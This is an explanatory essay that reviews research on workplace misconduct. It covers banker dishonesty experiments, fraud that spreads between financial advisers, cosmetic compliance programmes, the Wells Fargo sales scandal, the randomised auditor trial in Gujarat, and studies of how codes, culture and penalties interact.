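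The employees who had answered questions about topics such as television reported winning 51.6% of their tosses, close to the 50% expected from honest reports. Those who had answered questions about their work reported winning 58.2%, and Cohn and colleagues estimated that 26% of this second group had cheated. They found no significant effect in similar experiments with 133 employees from other industries and 222 students.

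Because employees were randomly assigned to the groups, neither the bank's recruitment nor their feelings about their boss can easily explain the difference. Chance is harder to rule out because the groups had only 61 and 67 members. With ten tosses each, luck alone would often produce a gap of two or three percentage points. A gap of 6.6 points is unlikely to be pure luck, but one experiment of this size cannot settle much about an entire industry.

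Later tests did not find the same effect. Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, tried to reproduce the result at other banks. According to Inverse, 148 employees of a bank in the Middle East and 620 of a bank in Asia played the coin-toss game, and thinking about banking did not lead to significant dishonesty in either group. The Asian sample was almost five times as large as the original, so it would very probably have revealed an effect of the original size. Maurer used the same design in a small sample of German cooperative banks and could not confirm the 2014 result either.

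These tests may have missed the banks with the worst cultures. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* reports that Rahwan's team approached 27 financial institutions, including 14 investment banks, but only two commercial banks agreed to take part. The original researchers replied that banks with a history of misconduct were probably less likely to let their employees participate, and noted that the bank in their own study was involved in trading and investment.

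Rahwan and colleagues seem right to advise caution in applying the 2014 finding to other populations. The mixed results could mean that some banks have a culture that encourages cheating and others do not, but they are weak evidence for this because nobody measured the banks' cultures beforehand and predicted which would show the effect.

### Misconduct that spreads between colleagues

Better evidence comes from the records of financial advisers, which the study of the licensing exam also used. In *Is Fraud Contagious?*, Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2018) asked whether advisers become more likely to commit misconduct when they gain colleagues who have already done so. The notorious case of Stratton Oakmont suggested that they do. After the investment firm was expelled from the industry, many of its advisers moved to other firms, where their new co-workers soon began to commit similar frauds.

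Such cases prove little on their own, because dishonest people may seek out employers who tolerate dishonesty. Dimmock and colleagues addressed this problem by studying mergers. When two advisory firms merge, they combine their branches in cities where both have one. Suppose both have branches in Boston and Chicago, and only the buyer's Boston branch has a history of fraud. After the merger, only the acquired firm's Boston advisers have new colleagues with bad records. The acquired firm's Boston and Chicago advisers came from the same firm and now work for the same new one, so a difference in company-wide policy cannot explain why one group later commits more fraud.

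In a 2015 version of the study, which covered 483 mergers, Dimmock and colleagues found that advisers were 38% more likely to commit fraud in the three years after a merger if their new co-workers had an above-average rate of past fraud. The absolute effect is smaller than that figure may suggest, because only about 1.8% of advisers committed fraud in those three years. For example, a 38% increase would raise a rate of 1.6% to 2.2%.

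To test whether the pattern could be due to chance, the researchers ran 5,000 simulations that assigned advisers to branches at random. The actual estimate was more than seven standard deviations above the simulated average.

They measured fraud by customer complaints, excluding those that customers withdrew or an arbitration panel dismissed. This measure does not depend on what employees think of their workplace, but it misses fraud that customers do not notice, and a branch with a bad reputation may attract more complaints for the same conduct.

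Poor controls at particular branches could also explain the effect. But the buyer's controls normally survive a merger, so if controls were to blame, the effect should appear mainly among advisers from the acquired firm. Dimmock and colleagues found no such difference. The effect was also somewhat stronger among advisers of similar age or the same ethnicity, as one might expect if people learn most from colleagues like themselves.

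The study gives stronger evidence for the influence of peers than for that of leaders. A supervisor's own history of fraud made no significant difference, and the main result barely changed when the researchers left supervisors out. Supervisors may still matter, because one with a clean record can excuse fraud by others, which the test would not detect.

It is also unclear what the advisers learned from their new colleagues. They may have come to see fraud as normal, as a theory of culture would predict. But they could also have learned how rarely anyone gets caught. In that case, more frequent audits might stop the spread without changing the culture.

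Good conduct seems to spread less easily than misconduct. In the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Team Building and Teamwork*, Dimmock and Gerken write that honest employees rarely prompt dishonest ones to make better choices. An employer may therefore do better to remove the advisers with bad records than to hope that a few good people will reform a bad branch.

A later study suggests that staff departures can reduce misconduct considerably. *Employee Misconduct Declines Post-Merger*, a trade report, describes research by the economists Heather Tookes and Emmanuel Yimfor on 510 mergers and acquisitions between 2011 and 2020. Misconduct disclosures at the acquired firms fell by 17–22% over three years. Tookes and Yimfor attributed this largely to problematic advisers leaving, rather than to a new culture or tougher compliance.

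But an adviser who leaves one firm may bring misconduct to another, as happened after Stratton Oakmont. No employer can prevent this alone, however good its culture. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority therefore places extra requirements on any firm that employs a significant number of advisers from disciplined firms.

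## The case that both need outside enforcement

An investment firm may hire advisers from a competitor disciplined for misconduct because they sell well, even if its own code forbids their methods. Cases like this support a third view, that neither formal programmes nor good leadership will restrain an organisation that profits from misconduct. Its managers will set up safeguards that satisfy outsiders but leave the profitable conduct alone, and its culture will gradually favour whoever brings in the money. The pressure to behave well therefore has to come from regulators, courts or other people who have no share in the profits.

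The argument about culture depends on who gets promoted and who leaves. Suppose the valve company's fastest production manager often skips burst tests, and the directors, who see only his output, promote him. He will probably choose deputies who work the same way. Engineers who object may miss their bonuses and leave, much as the advisers with more ethics training tended to leave firms during a scandal. Ten years later, most of the senior staff may sincerely think the test is a formality, although nobody set out to create a bad culture.

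### Cosmetic compliance

Cosmetic compliance means having a programme that lowers an organisation's legal liability without reducing misconduct. Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, argued that American law encourages it. Courts and regulators treat an organisation more leniently if it has an effective programme, under the sentencing guidelines and in environmental, health-care and employment cases. But they can't easily tell whether a programme works, especially after the event, so they rely on visible signs such as a code, training sessions and a complaints procedure. A company can adopt all of these without changing how it makes money.

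Some invented figures show how this could backfire. Suppose the valve company saves $2 million a year by skipping tests but faces a 10% chance of a $30 million penalty. The expected penalty is $3 million, so skipping tests doesn't pay. Now suppose a court would halve the penalty if the company had a programme that costs $200,000 a year and changes nothing on the production floor. The expected penalty falls to $1.5 million, and the company can expect to gain $300,000 by skipping tests and paying for the programme.

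Krawiec gave two reasons why a company might choose a programme that doesn't work. Breaking the law may profit the company as a whole if penalties are low or detection is unlikely. Or managers may benefit from misconduct while shareholders bear most of the losses. For example, a production manager whose bonus depends on this year's shipments may have moved to another employer by the time a valve bursts.

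Companies have also used ethics programmes to keep regulators away. In the mid-1980s a whistle-blower revealed fraud, overbilling and kickbacks among American defence contractors, and 55 of them agreed to adopt ethics codes and appoint ethics officers. Krawiec describes this as a largely successful effort to fend off federal regulators. The programmes may still have been useful, since a company can adopt a useful safeguard for selfish reasons.

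Some of her best examples come from harassment law, under which an employer can sometimes avoid liability by showing that it took reasonable care to prevent harassment. In one case, a court accepted that an employer had done so with a policy, a two-hour training session and a complaints procedure that the plaintiff had not used. In another, a plaintiff had complained informally to three managers at the supermarket chain Publix. The court still held that the company didn't know about the harassment, because she had not used the channels named in its policy.

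Judges in criminal cases have been harder to satisfy, or have had fewer chances to be lenient. Only two organisations received a lower sentence for an effective programme from 1994 to 2001. But Soltes (2018) points out in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corporate Compliance Programs* that prosecutors also consider a company's programme when they decide whether to bring charges, so the company may benefit before sentencing. He adds that managers themselves struggle to measure what their compliance spending achieves. A cosmetic programme therefore need not be intended to deceive. The directors may believe in it, as the court does, because they see the training records and not the production floor.

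Krawiec thought that most managers were genuinely committed to preventing violations. She objected that the law gives honest and dishonest companies the same reason to buy a programme, so even a well-run company has to pay for components it may not need.

### How a programme loses its hold on staff

Krawiec focused mainly on how programmes look to courts and regulators. MacLean and Behnam (2010), in *The Dangers of Decoupling*, examined what can happen inside a company when a programme is disconnected from its main business. They studied a large financial services firm in the American life insurance industry, where deceptive sales practices had become widespread.

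In their explanation, a compliance programme makes the firm look respectable to outsiders but has little effect on how it sells. Employees notice this, stop regarding the programme as legitimate and ignore it. Deceptive selling can then become a normal part of the job, which new recruits learn from experienced colleagues. Meanwhile, the firm's good reputation gives outsiders less reason to look closely. When the deception comes to light, the firm loses the approval that the programme was supposed to secure.

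If this is right, an empty programme can be worse than none, because a company with no compliance staff would at least make a regulator suspicious. But MacLean and Behnam built their theory from one firm, which isn't enough to establish how often programmes fail in this way.

*When Organizations Don't Walk Their Talk*, a later survey by MacLean, Litzky and Holderness of 182 professionals in pharmaceuticals and financial services, gives the theory some support. Where companies had adopted ethics programmes without putting them into practice, employees were more cynical, saw the programme as less legitimate and were more likely to feel that their employer had broken its side of the psychological contract. Decoupling was also associated with more unethical behaviour. However, cynical employees may be more likely to say that a programme isn't put into practice, so the survey doesn't establish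 that decoupling caused the cynicism.

### Programmes and official violations

If most programmes are cosmetic, companies that have them should break the law about as often as companies that don't. Krawiec found only three large studies that had tested the assumptions behind the sentencing guidelines, and none found that programmes deterred violations.

The most recent was by McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers (2002), who compared American companies' ethics programmes with their violations of federal workplace-safety rules over time. They measured every component in the guidelines except having a named person in charge, and found that the programmes had no effect on illegality. Their one robust result was that companies with more of these components had more wilful and repeat violations, the kinds most likely to involve managers. They speculated that some companies use programmes to hide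 managers' involvement or reduce their liability for deliberate offences.

There are more innocent explanations. A company can commit a repeat violation only if inspectors have caught it before, and being caught may be why it adopted a programme. Many ethics programmes also concentrate on matters such as bribery and conflicts of interest, so they may do nothing to keep the guard rail on a machine. The study is decent evidence that a general ethics programme doesn't make factories safer, but much weaker evidence that programmes conceal crimes.

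Mathews (1987) found a similar result. She counted the actions that four federal agencies took against 485 corporations from 1973 to 1980 and found little relationship between codes and violations. Corporations whose codes mentioned protecting the company's reputation had more violations. One explanation she offered was that executives at law-abiding companies may feel no need to convince anyone of their good name. Her data predate the sentencing guidelines, so they are weak evidence about modern programmes with training and audits.

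Profitability seems to matter more consistently. *Motive, Opportunity, Choice, and Corporate Illegality* (McKendall and Wagner, 1997) studied 80 American industrial organisations and found more serious environmental violations in less profitable industries. The 2002 study also linked lower company profits to more safety violations. These results suggest that companies break rules to save money when profits are low, which is slightly different from the claim that the most profitable misconduct is the hardest to stop. In both cases, managers weigh the rule against the financial effect of following it, which a code does little to change.

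### What Australian regulators got for their efforts

Australia offers some evidence of how companies respond when a regulator pushes them to build compliance systems. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces the law against practices such as price-fixing and misleading advertising, had encouraged such systems since 1991 and sometimes forced companies to adopt them. Parker and Nielsen, in *Do Businesses Take Compliance Systems Seriously?*, surveyed 999 of the country's largest businesses about what they had put in place. They also drew on 100 earlier interviews with regulators, lawyers, compliance advisers and people whose businesses had faced enforcement.

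They concluded that most businesses had built their systems in a "partial, symbolic and half-hearted" way. Procedures for handling complaints were common, but businesses had adopted the other components less fully. Handling complaints helps businesses keep their customers, so this is the component one would expect companies to adopt without much outside pressure.

Enforcement action by the ACCC did lead companies to adopt more complete compliance systems. This only partly supports the case for outside pressure, because the survey covered what systems companies had, not how often they broke the law. Australian courts consider a company's compliance system when they set penalties, so a company under investigation has a motive to improve its paperwork. Some judges have asked for more than paperwork. In a 2002 case against Wizard Mortgage, the judge criticised the company for relying on generalities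 and producing no internal documents about its compliance programme.

The regulator also took very few cases to court. In the 2003–2004 financial year it received 48,724 complaints and inquiries, investigated 634 and took 20 to court, or about one in 2,400. Many of the complaints probably had no merit, but a company that saw those numbers would not expect to be taken to court.

### Wells Fargo's sales targets

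The sales scandal at Wells Fargo, a large American bank, shows that a company can enforce its rules vigorously and still fail to stop misconduct. In 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million to settle investigations into sales practices that had pushed employees to open as many as 2.1 million accounts without customers' permission, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*. The bank's independent directors then hired a law firm, which held 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents.

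Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) describes a bank with many formal mechanisms. It had a written statement of its values, an internal investigations group, an audit department, and corporate risk, legal and human resources departments. The Community Bank, the retail division where the misconduct took place, had its own risk officer. The bank also dismissed about 5,300 employees for breaking its sales rules.

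Warnings also reached the investigators. Allegations about improper sales rose fairly steadily from the second quarter of 2007 until the end of 2013. Report counts alone can mislead, but the directors' consultants also had figures for the share of new accounts into which customers put money, which fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. Together, the two trends suggest that sales practices were getting worse, although an empty account is not necessarily unauthorised.

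The bank's leaders had the information to see a pattern, but they treated each case as the fault of a bad employee. Sales targets kept rising. Regional leaders objected that staff were selling products that customers neither needed nor used, and the division's senior managers replied in effect that the bank had to accept some poor-quality accounts to keep sales high. The senior managers worried that stricter standards would also reduce sales of accounts that customers wanted.

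Dismissals could not deter much under these conditions, because employees believed they could also lose their jobs for missing their targets. Suppose an employee thinks she has a 30% chance of dismissal if she misses her target, and a 5% chance if she meets it by opening a false account. Stricter policing might raise the 5% to 15%, but cheating would still be the safer choice. Lowering the target would remove the problem more easily. Employees who broke the rules blamed pressure to meet their targets more often than the prospect of a bonus.

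For years, nobody outside the division forced it to change. The bank was decentralised and encouraged managers to "run it like you own it", and its central risk and legal staff usually deferred to them. Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the Community Bank, and her risk officer kept the number of dismissals from the board. The directors learned the number only from the 2016 settlements with the Los Angeles city attorney and two federal regulators.

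The timing fits the case for outside pressure fairly well. Allegations peaked in the quarter when a newspaper exposed the practices in Los Angeles, then fell as the bank gave the problem more attention. The bank announced the end of product sales targets in September 2016, the month of the settlements, and later took back or withheld more than $180 million in executives' pay. However, it had already reduced its planned sales targets for 2013, and the share of accounts with money in them began to recover that year, so internal objections may have had some effect before the newspaper's report.

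The scandal also doesn't fit the simplest version of the theory, in which a company tolerates misconduct because it is profitable. An empty account earns a bank very little. The managers whose sales figures looked better had more to gain than the shareholders, as in Krawiec's second explanation. The directors thought Tolstedt and her risk officer probably hid the dismissals to deal with the problem on their own terms, not to encourage misconduct.

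The directors were hardly neutral judges. According to a California State Assembly briefing, the four who oversaw the investigation included the chair of the board's risk committee. Bloxham (2017) wrote in a Fortune commentary, *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, that their report failed to find the root causes, prevent a repetition or restore trust. The directors' findings about the division are fairly credible because they are detailed and damaging to the bank. Their conclusion that managers kept the board uninformed deserves more caution, because it reduces the directors' share of the blame.

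### The auditors of Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives much better evidence of cause and effect. The state requires many polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Under the usual rules, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a client.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year trial at 473 plants. They left about half the plants, chosen at random, under the usual rules. For the others, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent a separate team to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also based part of the auditors' pay on the accuracy of their readings.

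Auditors working under the usual rules reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine matter in smoke. The researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

Plants with the new audits also reduced their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters accounted for much of the reduction. This improvement is modest, but it came from changing only the auditors' incentives, without new pollution limits or higher fines. Presumably the plants expected the regulator to act on an honest report, since it could close them.

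The trial's random assignment avoids the main weakness of the company surveys, which is that better-run companies may choose better safeguards. Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so dishonest individuals don't explain the false reports. The trial can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together. For example, a fixed fee from a central fund might achieve little if nobody checked the readings.

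The Gujarat trial's results are evidence against letting a company pick and pay its own auditor, an issue that also arises for outside auditors of AI developers. Even without bribes, lenient auditors will end up doing most of the audits if strict ones lose clients to them. Companies could still pay for audits through a common fund, as long as somebody else chose the auditor. Internal auditors have a similar conflict of interest because they depend on the company for their salaries and promotions, although the trial did not test them.

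More enforcement does not always help, however. In a second experiment in Gujarat, run over roughly the same period, Duflo and colleagues more than doubled a plant's chance of a government inspection (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). Inspectors cited more violations, but the regulator did not impose costly penalties more often, and average pollution did not fall significantly. The extra inspections mostly turned up lesser offenders, whom the regulator had little interest in punishing. Outside pressure seems to work when it produces reliable information about serious violations and somebody acts on it.

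### What outsiders cannot see

Defenders of internal safeguards can reasonably reply that regulators depend on them. The ACCC usually waits for a complaint before it acts, and a whistle-blower exposed the defence contracting scandal. An inspector who visits the valve company once a year can check the test records, but only the staff know whether anyone ran the tests. For this reason, Lytton and Swenson (2002) argued in *The Effective Answer to Corporate Misconduct* that governments should encourage companies' own compliance programmes. On this view, a regulator that dismissed all such programmes as cosmetic would discourage the people most likely to bring it evidence.

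Outside enforcement may also work partly by improving internal management. Mendeloff and Gray (2005) contrast two explanations of how safety inspections could reduce injuries. The traditional explanation is that a company already weighs the costs and benefits of safety, and inspections change that calculation. The other is that managers have been focused on other things, and an inspection draws their attention to hazards. If inattention is the problem, a good safety manager or a worker who speaks up could have the same effect without the threat of a fine.

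Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton (2004), in *Social License and Environmental Protection*, also found that some pulp and paper mills went beyond their legal duties, partly because local communities and environmental groups expected it. This is still outside pressure, but it doesn't come from a regulator, and managers have to decide how seriously to take it. In Gujarat, about 41% of plants met the particulate limit under the usual rules, even though an auditor would probably have passed them if they hadn't. Fear of an honest audit can't explain their compliance, though some may have had cleaner fuel or newer equipment.

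## Comparing formal and implicit mechanisms in the same study

Regulators can require formal mechanisms, such as a code or an auditor, much more easily than implicit ones, such as a production manager who sets a good example. These requirements will achieve much only if formal mechanisms themselves reduce misconduct, and aren't mostly found at companies that would behave well anyway. Researchers can't distinguish these possibilities by measuring only codes, so several have measured formal and implicit mechanisms together.

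*Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010) pooled more than 30 years of research on unethical choices at work. It divided the possible causes into features of the person, the moral issue and the organisation, and concluded that no single one of these explains unethical choices. Merely having a code of conduct had no detectable effect, but people made fewer unethical choices where the organisation enforced its code.

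Enforcement is partly formal and partly implicit, because a disciplinary policy depends on managers' willingness to apply it. CIPD, the British professional body for human resources, advises employers that a code will do little unless they enforce it actively and consistently for all employees, including high performers. Engineers at the valve company would learn more if it dismissed its fastest production manager than if it dismissed a mediocre one.

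### Codes and the managers who apply them

Kaptein's study of codes shows in more detail how the two kinds of mechanism compare. He surveyed 2,390 people at American organisations with more than 200 employees, and asked how often in the past year they had seen various kinds of misconduct, such as misleading promises to customers. He then added factors to a statistical model in stages and recorded how much of the variation in their answers it could account for:

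| Factor added | Variation accounted for so far |
|---|---|
| Age, gender, location and rank | 0.5% |
| Existence of a code | 2.4% |
| How often the company communicates about it | 5.1% |
| How well the company communicates about it | 16.0% |
| How many issues the code covers | 17.7% |
| How far senior and local managers build it into daily work | 30.9% |

Without the 0.5% due to personal details, the total is the 30.4% mentioned earlier. In the published version, *Toward Effective Codes* (Kaptein, 2011), the full model accounts for 32%.

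The figures depend on the order in which Kaptein entered the factors. The number of issues in the code added only 1.7 percentage points with communication already in the model, but it would have added 10.5 if entered straight after the existence of a code. Employees who find the communication useful also tend to know more about the code's contents, and this overlap is counted toward whichever factor is entered first. Managers were entered last, the least favourable position, and still added 13 points. The link with misconduct was about twice as strong for local managers as for senior ones.

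Before Kaptein took communication and managers into account, people who knew of a code scored about 0.3 standard deviations lower on observed misconduct than people who didn't. That is close to the effect on managers' intentions in the randomised test of ten codes. A code's existence can have a modest benefit and still explain only 2% of the variation in observed misconduct, because workplaces differ in so many other ways.

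More surprisingly, the link changed direction when Kaptein added communication, content and managers' behaviour to the model. Having a code and frequent communication about it were then both associated with slightly more misconduct. He concluded that a badly implemented code can be counterproductive. He also mentioned another possible explanation, that employees who hear a lot about a code become better at recognising misconduct and so report seeing more of it.

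Another reason to give the change of direction little weight is that it is unclear which respondents are compared in the full model to estimate the effect of having a code. People at a company without a code can't say how well managers apply one, and Kaptein treated their answers to such questions as missing.

The survey items about managers covered whether they set reasonable performance goals, were good role models, were approachable with bad news and would respond properly to misconduct. An employee could agree with every item at a company that had never written a code. Kaptein called this factor the "embedment" of the code, but it mostly measures leadership and culture, and several of the items closely resemble his dimensions of ethical culture. His results are therefore better evidence for implicit mechanisms than for well-implemented codes.

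One survey question probably exaggerates the link. Employees said whether their managers would never authorise unethical or illegal conduct to meet business goals. They also reported misconduct by "employees or managers", so an engineer who has watched her manager order a false test record will report misconduct and also rate him badly, which makes the same incident count as both cause and effect.

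### When culture accounts for the whole link

Park and Blenkinsopp (2013), in *The impact of ethics programmes and ethical culture on misconduct*, tested whether ethics programmes affect misconduct through an organisation's culture. They used data from a national ethics survey of public service organisations in South Korea. They found that culture fully mediated the relationship between programmes and misconduct, which means that no separate link remained once they took culture into account.

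Those who favour implicit mechanisms can cite this result, because a programme made no difference among organisations with equally good cultures. Their opponents can reply that the programmes may be why some cultures were better. Most of the surveys described so far covered businesses. This result suggests that culture also matters in public bodies, even though they rarely have sales targets like those at Wells Fargo.

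Park and Blenkinsopp assume in their model that programmes come before culture, but a test of mediation can't confirm that order. It shows only whether the link between two variables disappears when a third is held constant, which could also happen if culture came before programmes.

### Two histories behind the same survey

Suppose there are 100 companies of equal size, half with strong ethical cultures and half with weak ones. In a strong culture 20% of staff commit some offence during the year, and in a weak culture 40% do. Suppose also that ethics programmes have no effect on misconduct. Directors who care about ethics tend to adopt one anyway, so 40 of the 50 companies with strong cultures have a programme, compared with 10 of the 50 with weak cultures.

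Among the 50 companies with a programme, the average rate of misconduct is (40 × 20% + 10 × 40%) ÷ 50, or 24%. Among the 50 without one, it is (10 × 20% + 40 × 40%) ÷ 50, or 36%. Misconduct is a third lower at companies with a programme, even though the programmes have not prevented any misconduct.

Now suppose programmes do work, but only by improving the culture. Half of the 100 companies adopt one for reasons unrelated to their existing culture, and their chance of having a strong culture rises from 30% to 70%. Average misconduct at these companies is 70% × 20% + 30% × 40%, or 26%. At the others it is 30% × 20% + 70% × 40%, or 34%. The programmes have prevented almost a quarter of the offences that would otherwise have occurred at the companies that adopted them.

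| | Useless programmes | Programmes that build culture |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with a programme and a strong culture | 40 | 35 |
| Companies with a programme and a weak culture | 10 | 15 |
| Companies with no programme and a strong culture | 10 | 15 |
| Companies with no programme and a weak culture | 40 | 35 |
| Misconduct with a programme | 24% | 26% |
| Misconduct without a programme | 36% | 34% |
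| Difference between companies with equally strong cultures | None | None |
| Offences that a programme really prevents, per 100 staff | 0 | 8 |

A researcher who surveyed either group of companies would find less misconduct at those with a programme, but no difference after controlling for culture. In both cases, she would report that culture fully mediated the programme's effect. Surveying 10,000 companies instead of 100 would not help, because the problem is not sampling error.

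Her answer would depend on her method. If the programmes are useless, she has to hold culture constant to discover it, because a simple comparison would mislead her. If they build culture, the simple comparison correctly gives eight points, and holding culture constant wrongly reduces the figure to zero. To choose between the methods, she needs to know whether the programmes or the culture came first, and she can't learn that from a survey that measures everything at the same time.

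Real companies are probably a mixture of the two, along with some that adopt a programme only after a scandal. The comparisons by Kaptein and by Park and Blenkinsopp therefore don't settle the central dispute. They are fairly good evidence that a programme achieves little where the culture remains bad, but they can't show how often a programme improves a culture.

### A bank before and after training

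Researchers can learn more about the order of events by measuring culture before and after a programme begins. Warren, Gaspar and Laufer (2014), in *Is Formal Ethics Training Merely Cosmetic?*, did this at a bank that was introducing formal ethics training. Two years after a single training session, employees still observed less unethical behaviour and intended to behave more ethically than before the training. They also thought better of the bank's ability to manage ethics, and the bank's normative structure, roughly the shared rules about how people should act, showed a lasting improvement.

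This result doesn't fit well with the idea that such programmes are useless. The researchers compared the bank with its own past, so a strong culture that predated the training can't explain an improvement afterwards. Other changes over the two years might explain it, such as a new chief executive, stricter regulators or the departure of the worst offenders, which seems to have happened after mergers between advisory firms. To rule out such causes, researchers would need to follow similar banks that introduced no training over the same period.

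Warren and colleagues also found that employees attached more importance to the bank's official values after the training, but that this gain disappeared after the second year while the other improvements lasted. This conflicts with the theory that training must instil an organisation's values to have a lasting effect on behaviour. Perhaps the employees learned what their colleagues would now tolerate, and kept acting accordingly even after the official values became less important to them. That would fit Guiso and colleagues' finding that a company's advertised values appear irrelevant to its performance.

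The study covers one bank, and its measures of misconduct come from employees. But it is better evidence than a single survey that a formal mechanism can change an implicit one, and the effect doesn't seem to require an elaborate programme. The study also counts against the strongest version of the claim that programmes are cosmetic, since a session adopted purely to impress a court would be unlikely to produce improvements two years later.

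### A phone from a supplier

Experiments avoid the question of which came first because the researcher decides what each participant sees. Koetz and Hudson (2025), in *The Influence of Formal and Informal Ethical Systems on Employees’ Unethical Decisions*, recruited 374 Americans with management jobs through an online platform and asked them to read about Alex, a manager who has shortlisted three suppliers for a contract. One of the suppliers sends Alex an expensive phone as a gift.

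The researchers varied three details of the story at random. The company's code either told staff to return any gift from a supplier or was silent on the subject. The stated punishment for breaking company rules was either possible dismissal and criminal action, or a verbal warning and some training. And during Alex's first 90 days at the company, the other managers had either returned every gift or kept them all. Participants then rated how likely Alex was to keep the phone, from 1 for extremely unlikely to 7 for extremely likely:

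| Code | Punishment | Colleagues return gifts | Colleagues keep gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear | Weak | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| Unclear | Strong | 1.8 | 5.6 |
| Clear | Weak | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| Clear | Strong | 1.9 | 4.3 |

Colleagues' behavior made by far the biggest difference, about three points on average. When colleagues returned gifts, participants expected Alex to do the same whatever the rules were. When colleagues kept gifts, a clear code and strong punishment together reduced the rating by almost a point, but neither did much alone. Even with both in place, participants thought Alex was much more likely to keep the phone than when colleagues were honest and the formal arrangements were at their worst.

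However, participants noticed the difference in colleagues much more than the differences in rules and punishments. Those who had read the clear code rated the company's rules only half a point clearer and stricter than the others did, and the strong and weak punishments differed by little more than half a point in perceived severity. Ratings of the colleagues' ethics differed by 2.7 points. The experiment is good evidence that colleagues matter, but a rule that staff had absorbed might have had a larger effect.

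Koetz and Hudson also asked why colleagues have this influence. Participants who read that the other managers kept gifts thought the company much less likely to punish unethical behaviour, although its stated policy was the same. This is the deterrence argument again, with people judging the risk of punishment by what their colleagues do. But participants' beliefs about punishment and the code accounted for only about a tenth of the colleagues' total effect, so most of it must come from something else, such as the wish to fit in.

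An earlier study by Koetz and Hudson used the same story and asked 275 people to explain their answers. In one group of 34, the code was clear and the punishment strong, but the other managers kept gifts. These participants mentioned colleagues 22 times as a reason Alex would accept the phone, but only three times as a reason they would accept it themselves. They mentioned their own morals 17 times as a reason to refuse, and Alex's only four times. Koetz and Hudson think that people underestimate how much others influence them. Participants may also think better of themselves than of a stranger. For an employer, this means that staff who sincerely promise to ignore bad examples may still follow them.

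All these answers concern an imaginary phone. Kish-Gephart and colleagues found that several of the causes they examined predicted actual unethical behaviour better than they predicted intentions. They suggested that people sometimes act on an ethical or unethical impulse instead of calculating. If so, a questionnaire that gives people time to reflect may understate the effect of an example or a threat at work.

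### When formal mechanisms help most

Tenbrunsel, Smith-Crowe and Umphress (2003), in *Building Houses on Rocks*, gave a general account of how the two kinds of mechanism interact, and called them together an organisation's ethical infrastructure. In Koetz and Hudson's summary, the formal mechanisms are embedded in the informal ones, and their effectiveness depends on the "real rules", such as who gets promoted and how colleagues behave. This implies that a code will fail if the organisation's culture is bad.

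Kaptein's survey gives this some support. In a separate analysis of people who placed both their senior and their local managers in the lowest quarter for applying the code, misconduct had no significant link with having a code, its content or how it was communicated. This group was much smaller than the full sample, so the analysis could have missed a modest effect.

Other evidence seems to point the opposite way. In *The Ethics "Fix"*, Smith-Crowe and colleagues (2015) found that formal systems did more to reduce deception when informal pressures pushed people strongly towards it, and had little effect otherwise. The gift experiment produced a similar pattern. According to the trade publication Management Issues, the Ethics Resource Center also found that formal programmes had only limited impact in organisations that already had a strong ethical culture.

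Part of this is arithmetic, because there is less misconduct to prevent in a strong culture. If a programme prevented a quarter of offences everywhere, it would lower misconduct from 40% to 30% in a weak culture, but only from 20% to 15% in a strong one. The second reduction is half the size and harder to detect, even though the programme prevents the same share of offences. In the gift experiment, participants with honest colleagues already gave ratings close to the bottom of the scale, so the rules could not have lowered them much further.

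The rest of the disagreement may depend on who is behaving badly. In the gift experiment, the other managers broke the rules, but the company said it punished violations, and nothing in the story showed that its directors were corrupt. In Kaptein's worst workplaces, the managers who would have to enforce the code were themselves rated poorly. A rule can probably help against bad colleagues if somebody above them is willing to enforce it, but it will do little if that person is also behaving badly.

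Suppose the engineers at the valve company have got into the habit of signing off untested batches, and a new plant director wants to stop it. A clear rule and a credible threat of dismissal would help her, and might work within months, long before the engineers came to see the test as important. But if the director wants the tests skipped, she won't enforce the rule. The company then needs safeguards she doesn't control, such as an auditor who reports to the board.

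This explanation fits the available studies, though none of them tested it directly. A researcher could test it by repeating the gift experiment and varying whether the corrupt people were Alex's colleagues or the executives responsible for discipline. If the explanation is right, a clear code and strong punishment should help when the colleagues are corrupt but do almost nothing when the executives are.

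### Penalties that are too small

Codes seem to need sanctions, but some experiments suggest that a weak penalty can be worse than none. Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999) had participants play managers in an industry that had agreed to limit its pollution, and found that they kept the agreement less often under weak penalties than under no penalties. According to Koetz and Hudson, a weak penalty encourages people to frame the decision as an economic one, and they then choose the most profitable option.

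Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) reported a similar effect outside the laboratory, in *A Fine Is a Price*. Day-care centres in Israel introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, and they kept doing so after the centres dropped the fine. Many had presumably tried to be punctual out of consideration for the staff, but now felt that they were paying for extra time. Economists call this crowding out, because a payment or penalty displaces a moral reason for the same behaviour.

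An invented example shows why the size of the penalty matters. Suppose that out of 100 production managers, 70 refuse to skip a burst test because they think it would be wrong, and 30 skip it to earn a $5,000 bonus. The company then announces that it will deduct $500 from the bonus for every missed test. If 20 of the 70 start to think of the $500 as the price of skipping a test, they will skip it too, because they still come out $4,500 ahead. The deduction is too small to deter the original 30, so the number who skip rises from 30 to 50.

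Now suppose the company threatens dismissal instead, with the 20% chance of detection and the $16,000 expected penalty used earlier. The same 20 managers may stop thinking about right and wrong and start to calculate, but they would now conclude that they are better off running the test. The original 30 should reach the same conclusion. Crowding out therefore does the most harm when a penalty is large enough to change how people think about a rule but too small to make breaking it unprofitable.

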